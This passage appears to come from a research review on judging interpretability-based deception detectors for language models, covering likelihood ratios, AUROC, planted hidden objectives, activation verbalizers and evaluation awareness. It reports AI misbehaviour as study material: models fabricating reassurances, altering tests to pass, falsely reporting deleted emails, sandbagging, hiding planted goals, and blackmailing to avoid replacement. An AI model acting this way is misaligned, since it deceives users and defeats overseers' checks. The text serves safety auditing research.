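Wrong labels distort the likelihood ratio, and most of the distortion can come from a few deceptive transcripts labelled honest. The feature discussed earlier fires in 80% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. If 5% of the transcripts labelled honest are really deceptive, its false alarm rate will appear to be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% = 4.95%, and the ratio will drop from 80 to about 16. If 5% of the transcripts labelled deceptive are really honest, the ratio will only drop to 76.

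The more damaging kind of error does occur. In one MASK scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know about a rodent infestation, which they do. The model said yes but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was dealing with them. MASK labelled the answer honest because it checks only whether the model contradicts one chosen fact.

### Intentions and algorithms

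These problems are hard because deception is defined by beliefs and aims, whereas a feature is part of a computation. Even with a complete description of the computation, an auditor would not know which parts of it amount to an intention to mislead.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda take their account of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Some philosophers also require an internal structure that represents what the system believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think such a structure might be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

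Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another, so someone who knows two of them can often infer the third. Biologists can guess what an animal wants, since most animals want food, safety and mates, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. A chatbot also acts only through text, so if it asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, it may have done nothing else that shows which statement it believed. Agents that run code and edit files are easier to interpret, because what they do can contradict what they tell the user.

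The relation between intentions and algorithms could be simple, with one feature that has to be active whenever a model deceives anyone. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also describe a chess program that picks its moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, and an opponent could learn to expect them. But the program needs no internal variable for discovered attacks, because the search finds each one separately. Deception in a language model could likewise be a real pattern in its behaviour without a corresponding feature.

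They do not think that language models work exactly like this. The example matters to auditors because it means that an inactive deception feature is little reassurance unless someone has shown that the model's deception depends on that feature. It also means that ground truth has to come from how a model behaves across many situations, since on Dennett's view attributions of belief rest on such behavior.

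### Five ways around the problem

Researchers have tried to work without unambiguous examples of strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider five ways of doing so and conclude that each is useful but none is sufficient by itself.

Researchers can look for statements that a model makes but believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes, decide whether a line in a story counts as a falsehood, and check that the prompt hasn't changed the belief. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

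A second approach is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. But deception that the model doesn't write about will end up among the honest examples, where labelling errors can matter a lot. All the deceptive examples will also contain explicit mentions of deceiving someone, so a feature could score well by responding to those words. Auditors can already read a plan that a model has written down, so they mainly need a feature to detect unwritten deception, and this one would be least useful for that.

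Researchers can also study deception that arises on its own, for example when a coding agent alters a test to pass it. The agent's actions then provide evidence about its beliefs, and nobody has told it to play a role. But natural cases usually have more possible explanations than constructed ones, and many may be reflexes. Current models may never deceive strategically in these settings.

Another option is to develop a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on complex ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that it might, since this approach has often worked in machine learning. But they object that nobody can check whether it has worked without clear cases of strategic deception.

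The remaining approach is to train a model organism with a known belief or goal. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of lying trains behaviour and may create only a reflex. A more promising method is to train the model on invented documents that describe a world in which some claim is true, so that it comes to believe the claim. This sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible, so researchers have to check that the model believes it. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, it may stop showing the behaviour that would have confirmed it. One solution is to plant a belief that also affects other behaviour. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may adapt its advice accordingly even if it won't reveal the belief.

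Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also propose a test that doesn't require labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins more than half the time, the detector is probably useful. But the test doesn't measure the detector's hit rate or false alarm rate. In a game like Werewolf, where some players are secretly werewolves, a detector might also help by recognising who the werewolves are, without detecting any lies.

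### The audit of a planted objective

The best-known model organism with a hidden goal comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They planted an objective that involved reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training. The model first read invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which claimed that reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

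The other five preferences help to distinguish an objective from a list of habits. We would not expect a model that had learned 47 separate reflexes to act on preferences it had read about but never practised. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model, and a simpler second stage. The resulting model exploited the held-out preferences as well as the practised ones. A version fine-tuned only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well. This is good evidence that the first version had learned something more general than a set of reflexes.

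Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the original model, and they report that three found the objective. The interpretability audit used an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents. This may have made the task easier than a real audit, where nobody knows which documents matter and there may be no incriminating ones.

Four teams are too few to measure how well a tool works, and human auditors can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game many times. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13% of its attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar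 model.

In their replica, Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that fired where the model was exploiting one of the supposed preferences, for instance when it recommended a film for no good reason or put a country's population in brackets. The feature also fired on the invented documents. But in the original Llama model, before any of this training, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to discussions of machine learning. An auditor who named the feature by what it responded to in the original model might have called it "technical content". Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

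A model organism gives researchers ground truth about the model as a whole, because they trained it to pursue the objective, but they don't always know whether the objective influenced a particular answer. They can count a hit when an audit finds the objective, but to measure false alarms they also need models without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. However, a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of these one time in four. The saboteurs also had not been trained in concealment.

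### Why a planted goal may be easier to find

How researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily others can detect it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two methods of planting them and two methods of teaching the model not to confess. Some models learned a behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. An AI investigator then used various tools to try to identify each model's behaviour.

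Tools that read or changed activations raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that learned from documents and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. For those that learned from demonstrations, the success rate was about 34% with or without the tools. SAEs helped little on any type of model. A hit rate from models that learned from documents may therefore not apply to models that acquired the same behaviour in another way, and a real model would probably acquire it in a way that neither method imitates.

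There is also direct evidence that narrow training leaves unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the models they came from. The differences revealed what the training had been about, even when the models processed unrelated text. Ordinary training uses large and varied datasets, so it would probably leave weaker, more scattered signals. The paper recommends mixing unrelated data into the training of model organisms to make them more realistic.

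A goal that arises in ordinary training might also develop gradually and become entangled with a model's useful abilities, whereas the planted objective in the Oxford study had a name and documented consequences. If such differences make planted goals easier to read, model organisms will overstate the hit rate. A failure on a model organism is still informative, because if a tool cannot find a planted objective, auditors have little reason to expect it to find a natural one.

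### What an activation verbalizer's descriptions can show

No one can plant evaluation awareness and then be sure when a model has it, because the model may recognise a test that researchers meant to be realistic or miss one that seems obvious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to validate their readings in another way. Their tool is a *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of an activation verbalizer and the second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description. Training reduces the average error

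‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description of it, and R is the model that turns the description back into an activation. An exact reconstruction would make the error zero. The trained systems removed 60% to 80% of the error that would result from always guessing the average activation.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To start with readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had prompted to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. The verbalizer therefore learned how to describe activations partly from another model's guesses.

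Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A nickname can likewise identify a person without describing them correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently built a similar system. That system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses each claim in a description separately instead of treating a good reconstruction as evidence for the whole description. Auditors need to do the same, because a description can be mostly right but wrong about the one claim they want to cite.

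Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the false details by checking descriptions against the text the model had been reading. A claim that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training improved the reconstructions.

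These checks work only for claims about the text. Readers can spot the mistake when a description includes a white jacket that isn't in the passage, but they can't use the passage to check a suspicion that the description attributes to the model. The verbalizer might be more or less accurate about a model's suspicions than about jackets, and its error rate for jackets doesn't show which.

Tests with planted answers address the question more directly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how each model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors the model with the Oxford objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the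 new tool and no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools.

That improvement is meaningful because the researchers knew the right answer, but the improvement depended on which layer's activations they read. Descriptions from a layer near the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from a later layer mentioned only individual preferences. An auditor who chose the later layer could have concluded that there was no common objective.

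Cases where a model knowingly says something false are harder to test this way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the model Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. A language model then judged whether the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that Qwen knew it was being untruthful, for example by calling the records "mock". The results varied so much with the random seed that the researchers did not use the test to compare autoencoders.

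### Checking readings of evaluation awareness without ground truth

To check their readings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues created situations in which Claude Opus 4.6 should be more or less likely to think it was being tested, and looked at whether the readings changed accordingly. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if a language model judged that any of the descriptions expressed awareness of being tested. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

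Anthropic first compared tests with real use. It reports signs that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and below 1% in claude.ai conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them. The method also flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, but these are probably false alarms, because both conversations were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

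Next, they rewrote the prompts from eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. Finally, they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they steered towards it and fell when they steered away.

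The agreement between these checks is good evidence that the readings track something connected with evaluation awareness, because a verbalizer that mentioned tests at random would not have produced this pattern. The results are weaker evidence that the readings track what the model *believes*, because each manipulation changed other things as well. Realistic prompts look less like exams, so a verbalizer that reacted to the format of exams would also have mentioned tests less often. Steering adds a representation of testing to the activations, and a verbalizer could report that concept whether or not the model believed it was being tested. The researchers told their judge not to count descriptions that only mentioned an exam-like format, but this wouldn't exclude descriptions in which the verbalizer had turned the format into a claim about testing.

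A reading of awareness is at least 26 times as common on SWE-bench Verified as in real conversations. That is a likelihood ratio for the transcript being a test, and the ratio for the model *suspecting* a test could be quite different. Suppose first that the false alarm rate is 1% everywhere. If the model suspected a test on every problem, the hit rate would be 26% and the ratio 26. If it suspected one on about a quarter of the problems and the tool detected every case, the ratio would be 100. But if the model never suspected a test and the programming format caused all the readings, the false alarm rate on these problems would be 26%, and even a hit rate of 100% would give a ratio below 4.

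A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions qualifies, which adds another uncertainty. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, this rule would flag about 5% of unaware transcripts. At 0.5%, it would flag 22%. These figures are only illustrative, because descriptions from the same transcript aren't independent, but small changes in the verbalizer or the judge could still change the reported rate a lot.

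In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers could compare these remarks with the verbalizer's readings, which showed awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did. This is partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of tokens long. But even tokens right next to such a remark had descriptions that didn't mention a test, so sampling more tokens might not fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

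## Measuring how strongly a feature favours the property

Researchers can estimate a feature's likelihood ratio from cases they already know to be deceptive or honest. They score each case on the feature, choose a cut-off, and divide the share of deceptive cases that pass it by the share of honest cases that do. The ratio can change several-fold depending on how they choose the cut-off and whether they count tokens, turns or whole transcripts.

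### Counting hits and false alarms

A probe or SAE feature produces a score for every token, so researchers need to combine these into one score per case, for example by averaging over the model's reply or taking the highest score in it. They then choose the cut-off on one set of cases and count hits and false alarms on another. If they used the same cases for both, they could put the cut-off just above the highest-scoring honest case. The feature would then have no false alarms, and its ratio would be infinite if even one deceptive case scored higher, which could easily happen by luck.

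Suppose that a feature fires in 40 of 50 deceptive test cases and in 5 of 500 honest ones. These are the rates of the example feature from earlier:

likelihood ratio = (40/50) / (5/500) = 0.80 / 0.01 = 80

The test set has ten times as many honest cases as deceptive ones, but this doesn't matter because each rate is calculated from only one of the two groups.

Another 550 cases would probably give different counts, so the estimate needs an interval. Statisticians usually calculate it on the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is approximately

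√(1/40 − 1/50 + 1/5 − 1/500) ≈ 0.45

Dividing and multiplying 80 by e^(1.96 × 0.45), or about 2.4, gives a 95% interval of roughly 33 to 193. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, the probability that a transcript is deceptive when the feature fires could therefore be from about 3% to 16%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only five false alarms. With twice as many deceptive cases and twice as many hits, the interval would still be about 33 to 192. With 5,000 honest cases and 50 false alarms, it would shrink to between 59 and 109. The feature was inactive in 10 deceptive cases and 495 honest ones, so the ratio for inactivity is about 0.2, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.35. Only more deceptive cases would narrow that interval much.

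The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Twenty turns from one conversation share a topic and a user, so they give less evidence than twenty turns from separate conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues allow for this in their tests of AI agents by repeatedly drawing whole episodes at random and checking how much the results vary.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate must also be measured over the same unit. Suppose a feature fires by mistake on 1% of honest turns, and an auditor flags a transcript if the feature fires on any turn. If the turns are independent, the auditor will flag about 15% of honest transcripts that are 16 turns long. With a hit rate of 80% per transcript, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.15, or about 5. Dividing the hit rate per transcript by the false alarm rate per turn would wrongly give 80.

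### When a test produces no false alarms

If a feature never fires in the honest test cases, its false alarm rate may still be above zero, and its ratio therefore finite, because a small test can miss a low rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent honest cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Researchers who see no false alarms can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n.

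After 500 honest cases without a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 0.6%. If the hit rate is 80%, the ratio is at least 0.80 / 0.006, or about 133, though this lower bound is somewhat smaller if we also allow for uncertainty in the hit rate. With only 50 honest cases, the upper bound is 6%, so we could not establish a ratio above about 17 even if the feature fired in every deceptive case. Establishing a ratio of 1,000 for a feature with an 80% hit rate would require about 3,750 honest cases without a false alarm.

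The same limit applies when researchers set a cut-off to achieve a chosen false alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) works out that if the cut-off is the r-th highest of m independent honest scores, the false alarm rate on new cases of the same kind follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, or a lower one if some scores are tied. For the fifth highest of 500 scores, the average rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.4% to 1.8%. For the highest of 100 scores, the average is also about 1%, and the 95% upper bound is 3%, which matches the 3/n rule. Collecting more honest cases narrows the range, but the cases in an audit may still differ from them.

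### Why AUROC does not measure the strength of evidence

Most papers on probes summarise performance with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A useless feature has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every deceptive case above every honest case has an AUROC of 1.

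The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not show whether anyone has found a good cut-off. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time. Half the conclusions were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger when the conclusion was valid, and ranking the conclusions by that gap gave an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off raised the accuracy to 81% without changing anything inside the model.

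An auditor who cites a firing needs the ratio at a particular cut-off. To see how this relates to the AUROC, suppose that honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

hit rate at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.33)

An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d of 2.33, so the hit rate at 1% false alarms is Φ(0), or 50%. An AUROC of 0.90 gives a hit rate of about 30%. The likelihood ratios of a firing at three different cut-offs are:

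| AUROC | Ratio at 10% false alarms | Ratio at 1% | Ratio at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 83 | 580 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 50 | 220 |
| 0.90 | 7.0 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 4.6 | 13 | 29 |

The cut-off matters more here than whether the probe is good or excellent. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, no probe can have a ratio above 10. Stricter cut-offs give stronger evidence when the feature fires, but they miss more deception. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only 22% of deceptive cases.

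The AUROC is even less informative when scores don't follow bell curves, and real scores may not. Suppose a probe gives its highest scores to the 5% of honest cases that are fiction, and ranks all other honest cases below every deceptive one. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at 1% false alarms only fiction passes the cut-off, so the hit rate is zero and every case the probe flags is honest. Another probe might rank 90% of deceptive cases above every honest case and scatter the other 10% evenly among the honest ones. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but its ratio at 1% false alarms is about 90.

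### Using the score itself

"The score passed the cut-off" and "the score was exactly this" are different pieces of evidence. The ratio of 50 for a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 is an average over every score that passes, from those that barely do to those far above. For an exact score, the likelihood ratio is the height of the deceptive curve at that score divided by the height of the honest curve. With the equal bell curves, it is

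likelihood ratio at score x = e^(d·x − d²/2)

where x is the number of standard deviations above the honest average. A score exactly at the 1% cut-off has a ratio of about 15, and a score one standard deviation higher has a ratio of about 150. An auditor who cites 50 for a transcript that barely passed is therefore overstating the evidence more than threefold. For a transcript far above the cut-off, the same figure would understate it.

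The ratio at an exact score is hard to estimate by counting, because few test cases will have nearly the same score. Researchers instead fit a smooth curve that converts scores to probabilities. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for probes that sort statements into three classes, using a logistic regression fitted on data set aside for the purpose. The researchers caution that a calibrated output need not equal any degree of confidence inside the language model. If a calibrated probe gives a 90% probability that a statement is a lie, about 90% of statements with that score are lies, but the model itself may be more or less sure.

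A probe is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 70% have the property. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) defines as the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, after grouping cases by their predictions. A probe with a low error can still be uninformative. If half the cases in a test set are deceptive, a probe that assigns 50% to every case has no calibration error, but its output gives no evidence about whether any particular case is deceptive.

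A probe's calibration also holds only for a particular base rate. If half of the calibration cases were deceptive, the prior odds were even, so an output of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, the same output implies a probability of about 0.9%. Auditors can correct for this by dividing the output's odds by the odds of deception in the calibration set to get the likelihood ratio, then multiplying that by the odds of deception in the transcripts they are auditing.

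### The deception probe of 2025

Many later probes build on one from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), it was trained to tell an instruction to be honest from an instruction to be deceptive, using simple facts such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe in *Strategic Dishonesty* was trained to make the same distinction.

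The researchers, rather than the model, supply these statements. They use the same words after both instructions and leave out the last five tokens, so the probe has access to "The blue whale is the" but not to whether the sentence ends in "largest" or "smallest". The probe should then have to rely on how the instruction has changed the model's state rather than on whether the statement is true.

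The test cases were much richer than the training facts and included a model that hides its insider trading, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, and role-play scenarios that encourage lying. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets such as the first two. The labels are open to dispute, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* cites this work as an example of using fictional scenarios to elicit deception.

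Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) rebuilt the probe and examined its cut-off. The intended method is to average the probe's scores over each reply, then set the cut-off so that 1% of replies to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, pass it. The 2025 paper reported that the probe caught 96% of the deceptive replies in the role-play set at that cut-off. But the released code had used the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the Alpaca replies. When Cooney and colleagues used one average per reply, as intended, the hit rate fell to 73.2%.

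The two methods can differ because a long reply contributes many tokens to the pool and a short reply only a few. Since the correction lowered the hit rate, it must have raised the cut-off, so more than 1% of Alpaca replies must have passed the original one. The ratio of 96 that the published figures imply was therefore too high. The corrected figures give

0.732 / 0.01 ≈ 73

By Royall's benchmarks this is still strong evidence, but the ratio compares lying in a role play with answering an ordinary instruction. It doesn't measure how strongly the probe's firing favours a lying character over an honest one, because the Alpaca replies contain no role-play characters. If the probe fired on 10% of honest replies in the role-play scenarios, the ratio for lying versus honest characters would be about 7.

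### Results from later probes

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and the probe's average AUROC across ten deception datasets was 0.689. With equal bell curves, that would mean a hit rate of about 5% at 1% false alarms, a ratio of about 5. The highest AUROC was 0.984, on a game in which the model had been told to lie, and the lowest was 0.374, on questions from MASK about known facts. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score higher than deceptive ones, so a high score on those questions may well be evidence of honesty.

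Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the two training instructions explained about 71% of the variance in performance, more than anything else the researchers varied. The choice of layer explained less than 3%. A different pair of instructions, which they selected on held-out examples, raised the average AUROC to only 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit on performance.

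Cooney and colleagues tested their version of the probe on 31 models instructed to lie and on 13 model organisms trained to hide a belief. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the hit rate and the share of honest cases that don't set off the probe. The median fell from 0.85 for the models instructed to lie to 0.52 for the model organisms, barely above the chance level of 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. If the scores for honest and deceptive cases formed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed cut-off would turn an AUROC of 0.75 into a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy probably came from a cut-off that no longer suited the scores.

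Two features with the same balanced accuracy can differ widely in how strongly they favour the property. A balanced accuracy of 0.85 could mean 71% hits and 1% false alarms, a ratio of 71, or 85% hits and 15% false alarms, a ratio of less than 6.

The most recent tests use probes to study agents that use tools. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and added some pressure or obstacle. One agent that had used up its query quota deleted nothing, but told the user it had deleted every eligible email thread. A language model compared the agents' reports with records of their actions and labelled the misleading reports. The researchers then had another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read the transcripts, and trained probes on that model's activations. These probes can provide evidence that a report is false,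 but they don't measure the internal state of the agent that wrote it.

On transcripts from Google's Gemini models, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. If its scores for positive and negative cases followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 71% of the positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 7 of 37, or 18.9%. It caught 21 at a 2% false-alarm rate and all 37 at 5%.

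The 18.9% hit rate is per transcript and the 1% false-alarm rate is per turn, so dividing one by the other, which gives 19, doesn't give a valid ratio. The agents averaged 16 turns, so as many as 15% of honest transcripts could contain a false alarm, which would reduce the ratio to almost 1. The AUROC of 0.979 rules this out if it refers to whole transcripts, as the counts suggest. It means that the probe ranks only 2.1% of pairs of honest and deceptive transcripts wrongly, and a pair is ranked wrongly whenever the honest transcript passes the cut-off and the deceptive one doesn't. Since 81% of the deceptive transcripts did not pass, at most 2.1% / 0.81, or about 2.6%, of the honest ones can have passed, so the ratio is at least 7. The same reasoning gives at least 12 for the looser cut-off, but both bounds are rough because there were only 37 deceptive transcripts.

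Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained better results with more training data (163,016 transcripts from 28 sources) and more complex probes, which combine information from several layers and many tokens. They also appended a question to each case, such as whether the model had responded truthfully, and compared the probe's scores after "Yes" and "No". In SHADE-Arena, where some agents have instructions to carry out a hidden side task, their probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

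On one large model, at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a strong text monitor did. Each extra percentage point of hits at that rate adds one to the likelihood ratio, so the probe's ratio was higher by 25 to 28. However, the researchers set each cut-off at the 99th percentile of the innocent steps in the test data itself. This fixed the false alarm rate at 1%, so the experiment didn't test whether a cut-off chosen beforehand would have kept it there.

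They also asked eight model organisms about hidden goals, including some the models didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, but only 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. The researchers think this model may not have believed it had the goal when it was asked. After they put an example of the behaviour in the context, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

Another of the models secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but not to free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The false alarm rate was 2%, so the ratios were 47 and 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model took on a different persona with free users, one that did not believe it had the goal.

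Reading a model's activations also needs to work better than asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the model's tendency to admit lying, which they measured from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight model organisms, the median AUROC was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe.

### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they began inferring mental processes from brain scans. For example, they might infer that someone is using language because the scan shows activity in an area that is active when people use language. They call this *reverse inference*. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* uses Bayes' theorem to assess such inferences.

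An ordinary brain imaging experiment estimates the hit rate but not the false alarm rate, which can be very high. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* notes that some brain structures are active in so many tasks that activity there reveals little about what a person is doing.

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack estimated the strength of one such inference. He used a database of published imaging experiments to compare how often Broca's area, a region associated with language, was active in language tasks and in other tasks. The likelihood ratio was about 2.3, well below Royall's benchmark of 8 for fairly strong evidence, even though few areas of the brain have a better-known function. At that ratio, activity in Broca's area would raise the probability of language processing from 50% to only about 70%.

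*When fixing problems kills personal development*, an imaging study that relies on a reverse inference, calls it too pessimistic to conclude from Poldrack's critique that all such inferences are invalid, as some researchers have. The arithmetic supports the study's view, since a more selective area would have a higher ratio. The study also describes a reverse inference that failed. Early experiments found that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflict between competing thoughts or responses, and many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict. Later work showed that mental or physical effort activates the same region even without conflict. Activity there could therefore favour conflict over rest quite strongly, but hardly favour it over an equally demanding task without conflict.

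## Ruling out chance and selective search

A 2009 brain imaging study showed how chance can produce false findings. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed, because it tested a great many places separately and did not correct for the few that would pass by luck.

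*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT. The researchers gave the model random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in the activations still correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of patterns tested would probably remove these correlations, but it would not remove patterns that are strong even in a random network.

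### Many features and many chances

Suppose an auditor monitors 20 features and sets each cut-off at the 99th percentile for ordinary transcripts, so that each feature fires on 1% of them. If the features are independent, at least one will fire on 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of ordinary transcripts. With 100 features, the figure is about 63%. The true figures are usually lower because real features overlap. For example, a feature for secrecy and one for deception will often fire together.

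The extra false alarms weaken the evidence if the auditor would have cited whichever feature fired. Suppose that one of the monitored features is the example feature from earlier, and that the others have nothing to do with deception:

| Features monitored | Deceptive transcripts where any fires | Honest transcripts where any fires | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% | 80 |
| 20 | 83% | 18% | 4.6 |
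| 100 | 93% | 63% | 1.5 |

An auditor who named the example feature beforehand can still use the ratio of 80 when it fires, but the ratio drops to 4.6 or 1.5 for an auditor who reports only that some worrying feature fired. Readers therefore can't judge the grading-criteria episode without knowing how many features Anthropic's pipeline was monitoring.

Searching a dictionary for the feature that best fits a test set is even riskier. Suppose researchers have ten deceptive and ten honest transcripts, and they look for a feature that gives every deceptive one a higher score than every honest one. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten transcripts rank highest, so a feature whose scores are unrelated to deception has a 1 in 184,756 chance of doing this. In a dictionary of 34 million such features, about 184 would separate the transcripts perfectly. With 100 transcripts of each kind, perfect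 separation by luck is practically impossible, but the best of the 34 million would still have an AUROC of about 0.7. Real SAE features are inactive on most texts, so fewer would succeed by luck, but choosing the best one would still favor lucky features.

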